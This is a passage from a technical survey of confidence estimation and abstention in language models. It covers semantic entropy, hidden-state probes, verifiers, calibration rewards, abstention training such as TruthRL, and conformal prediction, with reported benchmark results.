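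*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes systematic overconfidence as a common limitation of these scores. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

Raising a filter's threshold can compensate for inflated confidence scores, but it can't separate answers with the same score. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence. It gave only eight different scores, and more than half of its answers had a score of exactly 95%. Declining 23.6% of the sentences gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next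 available threshold, the first to reach 98%, meant declining 39.7%.

The proposed remedy uses the probabilities the model assigns to the digits. If the model writes "95" but "85" was almost as likely, the score becomes an average of the digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. The method produced at least 630 different scores on each of four data sets, and the system could reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews by declining 28.1% of them. It requires token probabilities, so it doesn't work with a model that returns only text.

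Ties also distort published comparisons. Many researchers compute the area under a curve of accuracy against the fraction declined by drawing straight lines between the available thresholds. In tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, agreement among four samples ranked first of five scores under this method, with an area of 0.81. When they held accuracy constant until the next available threshold, it ranked last, with 0.68. A system can reach the points between thresholds by declining some of the tied answers at random, but its accuracy there is lower than the straight line shows.

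### Agreement among samples and semantic entropy

When a model lacks the information to answer a question, its answer often changes from one attempt to the next. A developer can therefore ask the question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and use the share of responses that give the most common answer as the score. Letters or labels are easy to count, but with free text a program must first decide which answers mean the same thing.

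Semantic entropy, developed by Farquhar and colleagues, does this in three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, ten in their main experiments.
2. A second language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other.
3. The program computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group. A higher value means less certainty.

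The full version estimates p from token probabilities. The discrete version uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs only text, and it performed about as well.

Suppose ten samples fall into three meanings, with seven, two and one samples. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. Ten samples with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai would give ln 3, or 1.10, the maximum for three samples. Entropy also uses information that the vote share ignores. A split of seven to three and a split of seven, one, one and one both have a vote share of 70%, but their entropies are 0.61 and 0.94.

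Ten samples with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, whether the model knows the answer or has learned a common misconception and repeats it ten times. No entropy threshold can then reject the misconception without also rejecting correct answers that score 0, and drawing more samples will not help. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work, Farquhar warned that the method does not catch consistent mistakes. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) makes the same objection to voting and proposes also rewording the question to see whether the answer changes.

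The grouping can also fail. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it gave the full date, 1 October 1998, in some samples and only the year in others. The program counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for both entropy computed from the exact wording and a classifier trained on hidden states. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in today's much larger models.

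Later results are mixed. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that semantic entropy was among the most consistent methods for models that process audio, although the methods' ranking varied with the model and the data. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* found that sampling methods based on meaning were best at ranking long, open-ended answers about images, while stated confidence was close to chance. But *The Origins of Stochasticity* reports an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.70 in one setting and 0.46 in another, so a developer can't assume it will work on new material.

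### Probes on hidden states

While processing text, a model computes long lists of numbers for each token, called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model's answer is right. To train one, the developer runs the model on questions with known answers and records the hidden states and whether each answer was right. Once trained, the probe needs almost no compute for each prediction. A probe can also use the hidden states from the question alone, which saves the compute needed to generate an answer. Wen and colleagues also describe probes that separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

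Because a probe learns from labelled mistakes, it can in principle recognise errors that the model repeats every time. But it may also learn features of its training questions that don't help it predict errors on other kinds of question. Damani and colleagues found that a probe trained on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.65 on mathematics and 0.53 on other subjects, barely above chance. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models do not normally give.

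### Separate verifiers

A verifier is a second model that judges the first one's answer. It can be trained on labelled answers. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the 7-billion-parameter base model this way, and it ranked mathematics answers much better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.78. On other subjects its AUROC fell to 0.55, so it had much the same weakness as the probe.

Another option is to prompt an existing model to question the answer. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) proposes *prover-verifier deliberation*, in which one model, the prover, backs its answer with three to five statements that can be checked one by one. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the weakest statement. After a challenge, the prover must defend the statement or change its answer. The system releases the answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover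 has never changed it.

This method was tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as the verifier. For comparison, Sonnet was also asked each question eight times, and its answer was accepted only if all eight samples agreed.

| Condition for giving the answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Model calls per question |
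|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 77% | 15.8% | About 3 |
| Verifier accepts after at least one challenge | 65% | 10.1% | About 6 |
| All eight samples agree | 72% | 8.5% | 8 |
| Eight samples agree and verifier accepts after a challenge | 54% | 3.7% | About 14 |

The three-call version of deliberation has nearly twice the selective risk of eight-sample agreement at slightly higher coverage, and the six-call version saves only two calls, so Sedoc and colleagues are generous in describing deliberation as comparable at a fraction of the compute. The stronger result is that the two methods miss different errors. All eight samples agreed on 12 wrong answers, which semantic entropy cannot detect, and the stricter verifier withheld eight of them. The study used few questions, though, and the 3.7% error rate is based on four errors in 107 answers.

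A verifier that doesn't know the subject can select the less accurate answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same pair of models was right on 15% of the answers it accepted and 22% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged answers it vaguely recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate. With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro verifying, the accepted answers were right more often than the others, at 59% against 31%. The system was still wrong on 41% of the answers it accepted, because a filter that ranks answers fairly well cannot ensure a low error rate on very hard questions.

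### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

All these methods take the answering model as it is. Damani and colleagues instead changed the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns more. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In their method, the model also states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward becomes

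R = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 0.5, they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

Let p be the true probability that the answer is right. The average reward is then

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

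The second term is smallest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared penalty alone, a model could get a perfect reward by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Some other penalties that encourage honest confidence can still favor deliberate errors, even when combined with the reward for correctness. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.5, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate error with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

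They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. The first four scores in the table are for a model trained with the ordinary reward.

| Score | AUROC on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | AUROC on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
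| Probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence after training with the calibration reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed, at 62% with the new reward and 63% with the old. The improvement in ranking on unfamiliar questions is the most useful result for a filter, since the other scores lost much of their already limited ability to rank answers there. An ECE of 0.21 is still large. The model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, so it can't be taken at face value on a new subject. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

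The advantage was smaller on mathematics, where the calibration reward gave an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the separate classifier. A version first trained on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty matched the classifier, but its accuracy on other subjects was 44%, compared with 53% for ordinary training.

Reasoning about uncertainty also makes the output longer. On HotpotQA, the trained model wrote 249 tokens per question, compared with 92 for the ordinary one. When told to skip the analysis and state only a number, it wrote 113 tokens and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the benefit came from the reward. The reward includes no option to decline, so the model always answers, and a threshold on q is needed to decide which answers to withhold.

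### Comparisons on the same questions

AUROCs from different papers are hard to compare because the questions and models differ. Merdjanovska and colleagues compare like with like, using Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks: two on the sentiment of film reviews, one on product searches and one on the topics of questions.

| Score | AUROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.57 | 4.0× |
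| Token probability of the label | 0.62 | 1.0× |
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 1.7× |
| Stated confidence with digit probabilities | 0.67 | 1.7× |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | 0.68 | 6.8× |
| Stated confidence with two best answers | 0.69 | 2.3× |

None of these scores ranks answers well by how likely they are to be right, and the ones that take more compute are not reliably better. Agreement does worst here, though it did not on GPQA Diamond. One likely reason is that four samples allow at most four different vote shares, so many pairs of answers tie.

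A model can also learn to predict, before trying a question, whether it can solve it. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had several open models attempt each training question five times, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for correct predictions. They measured success by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for both possible predictions. Macro-F1 evaluates yes-or-no decisions, so it can't be compared with an AUROC.

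For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, the trained prediction reached 0.80, compared with 0.78 for agreement among five answers, 0.76 for the lowest token probability in a single answer and 0.75 for semantic entropy. Untrained methods that used only the question reached at most 0.57. The trained prediction scored only slightly higher than agreement, but it needs only about 150 tokens and no attempt at an answer.

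Two details make the result a weaker guide to selective risk. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one of the five attempts was right, so a model could correctly predict success on a question it usually gets wrong. The test also mixed easy and hard collections of problems. When Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues shuffled the predictions within each collection, macro-F1 fell by only 3 to 10 percentage points across six models. Much of the score therefore came from telling easy collections from hard ones rather than from judging individual questions.

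### Scores for closed models

Many commercial models return text without token probabilities, so most published scores can't be computed for them. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods, of which 16 need access to the model's internals and 11 work from the text alone. Developers using these models can use only stated confidence, agreement among samples, discrete semantic entropy and a prompted verifier.

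For short free-text answers, discrete semantic entropy with about ten samples has the best support, provided that the developer can make the extra calls. For multiple-choice questions, counting identical answers serves the same purpose without comparing meanings, as the Sonnet results on GPQA Diamond illustrate. If only one call is possible, asking for the two best answers with a probability for each is better than asking for a single number. This method also beat agreement among four samples in the classification tests.

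A verifier is worth adding when the main worry is that the model repeats the same error across samples, because measuring agreement between samples cannot detect such errors. The developer should first check, on labelled questions from the intended subject, that the answers the verifier accepts are more accurate than those it rejects. The developer can also use these questions to find which of the other scores has the lowest selective risk at the coverage the system needs.

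## Training a model to abstain or setting a threshold outside it

In selective answering, the model answers every question, and a separate rule withholds the answers whose confidence scores fall below a threshold. In abstention training, the developer fine-tunes the model to reply "I don't know" itself.

The best argument for selective answering is that the developer can move the threshold at any time, so one model can serve a pub quiz at 95% coverage and a pharmacy at 40%. The argument for abstention training is that the model needs no extra calls and can use everything it computes about a question, rather than a single number, to decide whether to abstain. Training may also improve the answers, because if the model is allowed to skip some questions, training can focus on the others. However, each trained model provides only one level of coverage.

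### Learned rejection in classifiers

Researchers debated this question for image classifiers before language models. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, credit Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) with first proposing to learn the predictor and the selection rule together. They compare this to an exam with ten questions, each on a different topic, of which students must answer five. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably beat one who studies all ten. Similarly, a network that will decline 30% of its inputs gains little from learning to label them.

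SelectiveNet has one output for the label and another, g(x), for whether to give it. Training minimises

selective risk + λ × max(0, c − φ)²,

where φ is the coverage on the training examples and c is the coverage the developer wants. Without the second term, the network could reduce its risk by answering almost nothing. The term disappears once coverage reaches the target, and Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32, so a network that covers 70% when the target is 80% has 32 × 0.1² = 0.32 added to its loss. A third output, which the network uses only during training, must label every image. Otherwise the network would settle on a subset of images before it had learned useful features, and overfit to the wrong ones.

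On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 2.43% at 90% coverage and 0.32% at 70%. An ordinary network filtered by its highest output probability had 2.89% and 0.42%. The gain is consistent but modest, and SelectiveNet needs a separately trained network for each level of coverage. The trained networks also missed their target coverage. One trained for 70% answered 77% of new images, so Geifman and El-Yaniv still set an external threshold, using a separate set of images to reset the cut-off on g(x).

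A network trained to abstain may have a lower risk at the same coverage because it labels images better, not because it chooses better when to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Feng and colleagues (2023) found that the gains of learned rejection can come from a stronger classifier. One way to check is to train a network with SelectiveNet's loss, ignore its selection output and rank its answers by their highest class probability. If this network does as well as the complete system, the learned selection rule has added nothing. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes a network of this kind.

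### Teaching a language model to say "I don't know"

The simplest form of abstention training uses example replies. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the usual recipe for R-Tuning, an early method. The developer finds the training questions that the model gets wrong and fine-tunes it to reply "I don't know" to them. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the model to always give the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if it had originally got the question right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. They count "unsure" as an abstention.

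*R-Tuning* (2023) reports tests on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The trained models were much more accurate on the questions they chose to answer than other models were on all the questions. Almost any sensible filter would produce this result, because it compares selected questions with the full set. A second result is more informative. The original model also did well on the chosen questions, so R-Tuning had picked questions whose answers the model already knew. The labels record what the model knew before fine-tuning, so a developer who changes the model has to collect them again.

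Reinforcement learning avoids the labels by rewarding the model's replies during training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version. The model produces a group of replies to each question. A right answer gets a reward of +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, normally 0. The training algorithm, GRPO, then makes replies that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. When the reward for abstaining was no higher than the reward for an error, the model almost stopped abstaining. With r = 0 it kept abstaining, more often on questions where none of its attempts was right and less often where at least one was.

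The value of r should determine how cautious the model becomes. If an answer has probability p of being right, it earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

Abstaining gives a reward of r, so answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 > r, or p > (1 + r)/2. This is Chow's rule again, with d = (1 − r)/2. The system with 1,000 questions in five confidence bands, whose answers are right 99%, 96%, 90%, 75% and 40% of the time, should respond as follows.

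| Reward for abstaining, r | Answering pays above | Bands to answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | All five | 100% |
| 0 | 50% | Top four | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | Top three, with the fourth a tie | 60% to 80% |

A developer who wanted a more careful model would therefore raise r and retrain. This should work, but it is slower than moving a threshold.

### A comparison at matched coverage

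Zhang and colleagues tested whether abstention training works and whether it beats a threshold. A model trained to abstain has only one level of coverage, so they counted how many questions it answered, took the same number of the most confident answers from the system with a threshold, and compared the error rates.

They then split the selective risk into parts. Let e be the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and c the matched coverage. Then

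selective risk = e/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D.

A, answering ability, is the net number of answers that training corrected (wrong answers made right minus right answers made wrong) divided by the number of questions answered. D, distinguishing ability or rejection precision, is the fraction of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. The formula is exact because a wrong answer can disappear only if the model corrects it or the system withholds it.

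In the 1,000-question example, e is 0.2. At 80% coverage the system declines the bottom band, where 120 of the 200 answers are wrong, so D is 0.6. A threshold leaves the answers unchanged, so A is 0. The selective risk is

0.2/0.8 − 0 − (0.2/0.8) × 0.6 = 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.10,

which matches the 80 errors in 800 answers. If training also corrected 24 of the released answers and spoiled 8, A would be 16/800 = 0.02 and the risk would fall to 8%, although the system had become no better at choosing which questions to decline.

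The experiments tested three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B) on three sets of short factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA). On average over the nine combinations, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on the original model's token probabilities, 74.8% for P(True) and 84.6% for semantic entropy. TruthRL was therefore no better than semantic entropy at choosing which questions to decline, and a comparison with token probabilities alone would have wrongly suggested that training teaches a model to abstain better. TruthRL still had a lower selective risk than semantic entropy, 26.9% against 31.3%, because its answers had improved, with an average A of 5.1 points.

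If the gain comes from better answers, a developer can get it without teaching the model to abstain. Zhang and colleagues did this with TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). They trained each model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then set a threshold on a confidence score. The table gives the average selective risk at each TruthRL version's coverage.

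| System | r = −0.5 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 27.3% | 26.9% | 28.1% |
| Original model, semantic entropy | 31.0% | 31.3% | 31.4% |
| Original model, probe | 31.2% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| TAPS, semantic entropy | 27.0% | 27.4% | 27.5% |
| TAPS, probe | 25.9% | 26.0% | 26.0% |

With a probe on the model's hidden states, TAPS had an average risk 1.5 points below TruthRL's and won 17 of the 27 comparisons. This lead comes from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three, on which TAPS won all nine comparisons, by 5 points on average. On the other two models, TAPS won eight of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. Overall, the two approaches seem about equally accurate at the same coverage, but only TAPS lets the developer change the coverage after training.

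R-Tuning did worse, with an average risk of 29.0%, compared with 23.6% for semantic entropy on the untrained model at the same coverage. UCPO, a newer method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training, had an average risk of 32.0%, compared with 24.6% for semantic entropy.

Accuracy training often weakened the model's own scores, especially in Llama, where token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy all became worse at ranking answers on some question sets. The probe remained effective because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. A developer can also add a probe to a model trained with TruthRL. On Qwen3-8B this sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, but the probe can only remove answers, so it cannot answer questions that the trained model has declined.

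These results come from one preprint on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering questions with short, known answers. The language model that graded the test answers agreed with human graders on 91% of a sample of 300. Nearly all its mistakes were right answers marked as wrong, so the true risks are probably lower than reported for every system. Much larger models, and models that search for information or work through long tasks, may behave differently.

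### Why rewards give so little control over coverage

TruthRL's coverage hardly responded to r. In eight of the nine combinations, the three versions differed by less than 5 percentage points, although the probability of being correct above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining had moved from 25% to 75%. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage moved in the wrong direction, rising from 38% with r = −0.5 to 46% with r = 0.5, even though the reward for abstaining was higher.

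The error rates count against one explanation that could make stable coverage reasonable, which is that the models were nearly always either sure or clueless, so that few questions gave them between a 25% and 75% chance of being right. With r = 0.5, a model that followed its incentives would answer only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the three models' answers were right 61% to 71% of the time, though the strict judge may account for part of the shortfall.

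Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller values of r on Qwen2.5-7B. At r = −1, where abstaining gets no more reward than an error, the model answered nearly everything. Coverage dropped abruptly at r = −0.9, where answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the probability of being correct is above 5%. Raising r further, up to 0, made little difference.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse a more extreme failure, in which training drives coverage almost to zero. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and an abstention earns 0. If the model answers with probability s and is right with probability q, its average reward is s × m, where m = q − λ(1 − q). Training changes s by adjusting an internal number v, and the effect of v on the reward is

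s(1 − s) × m.

The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 at s = 0.5 but about 0.001 at s = 0.001. A model that answers once in a thousand attempts therefore produces almost no answers for training to reward, even on questions it would get right.

Developers usually rely on a penalty, the KL term, to prevent this. It grows as the model drifts from its original behaviour. Che and colleagues show that the penalty's effect on v contains the same factor s(1 − s), so it fades at the same time as the reward's effect.

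The drift begins if answering everything loses points on average. Training could then lower s only for the hard questions, and would come close to Chow's rule if each question had its own v. But a model's decisions on different questions depend on the same parameters, and answering less often everywhere is a quick way to stop losing points. In the 1,000-question example with a penalty of 9, answering everything scores 800 − 1,800 = −1,000, answering nothing scores 0, and answering only the top two bands scores 390 − 90 = 300. A collapsing model's score rises from −1,000 towards 0 and stays there, and a developer watching the reward sees steady improvement.

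To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions in which answering every question lost points. They then tracked 500 easy questions, which the model got right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer one of them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else unchanged, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability fell just as fast, stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps and then partly recovered.

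This is good evidence that the mechanism is real, but not that it is common, because Che and colleagues built the mixtures to meet the conditions of their proof and made the models choose between answering and refusing with their first token. The mechanism also doesn't fully explain the TruthRL results, which Zhang and colleagues connect with it, since coverage there stayed between 19% and 92%. Che and colleagues see no contradiction with TruthRL's success. TruthRL's default rewards amount to a penalty of 1, so a model would have to get fewer than half of its training questions right to collapse.

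Another part of their analysis fits the TruthRL results better. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four errors and one abstention, each error has a reward of −1 and the abstention has a reward of r. If r is −0.9, the average is −0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the abstention gets a score of 0.08/0.04 = 2. If r is 0.5, the average is −0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the score is again 1.2/0.6 = 2. The division removes r whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome, so r matters only in groups that contain right answers, errors and abstentions together. Che and colleagues similarly prove that when a model rarely answers, a penalty of any size acts like a penalty of 1, and the cut-off moves to 50%.

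This could explain both the sudden drop between −1 and −0.9 and the flat response after it. But this explanation comes from a calculation using the formula, and confirming it would require training without the division.

Che and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, then apply a threshold to that confidence after training to select which answers to release. The reward is essentially Damani and colleagues' calibration reward, with α points instead of 1 for a right answer. Che and colleagues recommend a value above 1, because at α = 1 a model that is always wrong and reports a confidence of 0 gets no training signal to improve. With α = 2, the 7-billion-parameter model finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy on the easy questions. A probe supplied the confidence in these runs, so they don't show that a model can learn to write out its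 confidence.

### Training a separate selector

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second component to judge its answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried both this and reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. They stated a confidence target τ in the prompt, gave 1 − τ points for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one, and tested two values of τ that were not used in training, 0.65 and 0.85.

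The selector was a copy of the model with a small set of added weights trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. The comparison method was a threshold on the original model's P(True), adjusted to match its accuracy on 500 other questions. The table gives averages over the two values of τ on TriviaQA.

| System | Coverage | Selective risk | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four reinforcement-learning recipes | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
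| Threshold on P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

The extra coverage comes almost entirely from τ = 0.85, where the P(True) filter released two answers out of 2,000. At τ = 0.65 the two filters had nearly the same coverage, and the selector cut the selective risk from 23.0% to 16.2%. This result is cleaner because the filters differed only in which of the same answers they released.

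None of the changes that Terven and colleagues made to the reinforcement learning gave a reliable gain across three runs. Raising τ from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the best recipe's coverage by only 2 points. These runs did not divide by the standard deviation, so that division cannot fully explain why τ had so little effect. They also point out that if every reply in a group is an answer, a higher τ lowers all the rewards equally, and subtracting the group average cancels the change. The comparison with the selector is uneven because the selector learned from 2,000 questions and the reinforcement learning used only 504.

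On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector scored −0.012 per question, better than the P(True) filter but worse than declining every question. Terven and colleagues had fitted the selector's probabilities on TriviaQA, and at τ = 0.65 only 54% of the answers it released were correct by exact matching. Exact matching is strict, however. In a sample of 150 replies, a human reviewer accepted 40 that it had marked wrong.

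### Incentives in the prompt

Someone who can't train the model can still state the incentives in the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the model for an answer and its confidence. They tell it that a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" +0.4, and add five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 70%. When the model abstains, they also ask for its best guess, so they can count how often it abstained when that guess was right.

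They compared the prompt with a threshold on stated confidence at the same coverage, using PopQA.

| Model | Coverage | Selective risk with I-CALM | Selective risk with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

Zong and colleagues report that the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld improved by an average of 28.7%. The change was about +78% for Llama, +16% for Gemini and −8% for GPT-5 mini, so most of the average improvement comes from Llama, the weakest model. The prompt is still much safer than just inviting the model to say "I don't know", which reduced Llama's coverage to 0.2%.

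The models did not choose between answering and abstaining by maximizing expected payoff. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini's selective risk stayed at about 42%, although answering was now the better choice only if the answer was more than 99% likely to be correct. When they raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, the risk fell to 28.5%. Abstaining now earned more than even a correct answer, yet the model still gave 68% of the correct answers it had available. Stated payoffs can make a model more careful, but a developer needs labelled questions to measure by how much.

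### Questions that have no right answer

All these comparisons use questions with known answers. They provide little evidence of whether a system can notice a fault in the question itself, such as when an owner asks for a dog's dose without giving the dog's weight.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the source of such failures in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each model's strongest tendency to start an answer with its strongest tendency to start an abstention, both measured just before the reply begins. The tendency to answer was stronger on 27% of the unanswerable questions. They traced the balance to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components that favour answering mostly act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstention act later, often too weakly to reverse the result.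 The models therefore carry information about whether a question is answerable that their replies do not reflect.

Making the abstention components up to three times stronger reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models abstained more often without getting much better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A small classifier using the same components as input raised the accuracy of the decision from 69% to 81% and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%.

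That classifier is an external rule with a threshold, so selective answering can handle ill-posed questions if its score is designed for them. Scores designed for factual doubt may fail. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.53 on the same questions, barely better than chance, probably because a model can fill in the same missing detail every time it answers, which makes its samples agree. Like a probe, the classifier needs access to the model's internals, and its labelled examples must include both kinds of question.

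Training can change the reply, which no threshold can do. If a user asks what dose to give a dog but leaves out its weight, a threshold can only withhold the answer, while a trained model can ask for the weight. A trained model can also correct a false premise or answer the part of a question that has an answer. Training on ordinary example replies doesn't guarantee this behavior, since it made the Tülu models abstain less often when the background lacked a necessary fact. Developers who want such replies will need to include examples of them in training. They can still use a threshold for doubtful facts, and each user can set it according to how harmful an error would be.

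## Conformal prediction and sets of candidate answers

When two answers are both plausible, a system can show the user both instead of picking one or withholding both. A prediction set is a set of candidate answers that contains a correct one with a stated probability, and conformal prediction is a general way to build such sets. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compares a prediction set to a differential diagnosis, a doctor's list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

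### Split conformal prediction

The method needs a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the worse a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. For multiple-choice questions, a common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gives to an option, so an option with a probability of 0.80 scores 0.20. The developer also chooses an error level α, such as 0.1 for a set coverage of 90%, and collects n calibration questions with known answers. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure:

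1. Compute the score of the true answer to each calibration question.
2. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. Call this score q.
3. For a new question, compute the score of every candidate answer and keep the candidates that score q or less.

This version is called "split" because the developer uses separate data for training and calibration. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* also covers the full version, which retrains the model for every candidate answer to every new question. That is impractical for a large language model.

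With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

| Probabilities of options A, B, C and D | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 | A |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.20, 0.05 | A, B, C |

A larger set indicates to the user that the model is less certain. A developer can also have the model answer the question again, choosing only from the options in the set, as in *Prune 'n Predict* (2025). This can help if the discarded options were distracting, but the model can't choose the right answer if it was discarded too.

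### Why the sets contain the right answer often enough

The proof uses the same counting argument used earlier to show that a new question's confidence score is equally likely to have any rank. The nonconformity score s of the true answer to the new question is unknown when the system replies, but the proof uses only its rank.

The true answer is in the prediction set exactly when s is no higher than q, the k-th smallest calibration score. Barring ties, this happens exactly when s is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. If the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, s is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks. The probability that the set contains the true answer is therefore

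k / (n + 1) ≥ (n + 1)(1 − α) / (n + 1) = 1 − α.

In the example, set coverage is 90/100, exactly 90%. Ties can only raise it. Without ties, rounding k up adds less than 1/(n + 1), so coverage can be far above the target only when n is small. If n is so small that k is larger than n, the system has to keep every candidate. Avoiding this takes at least nine calibration questions for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01.

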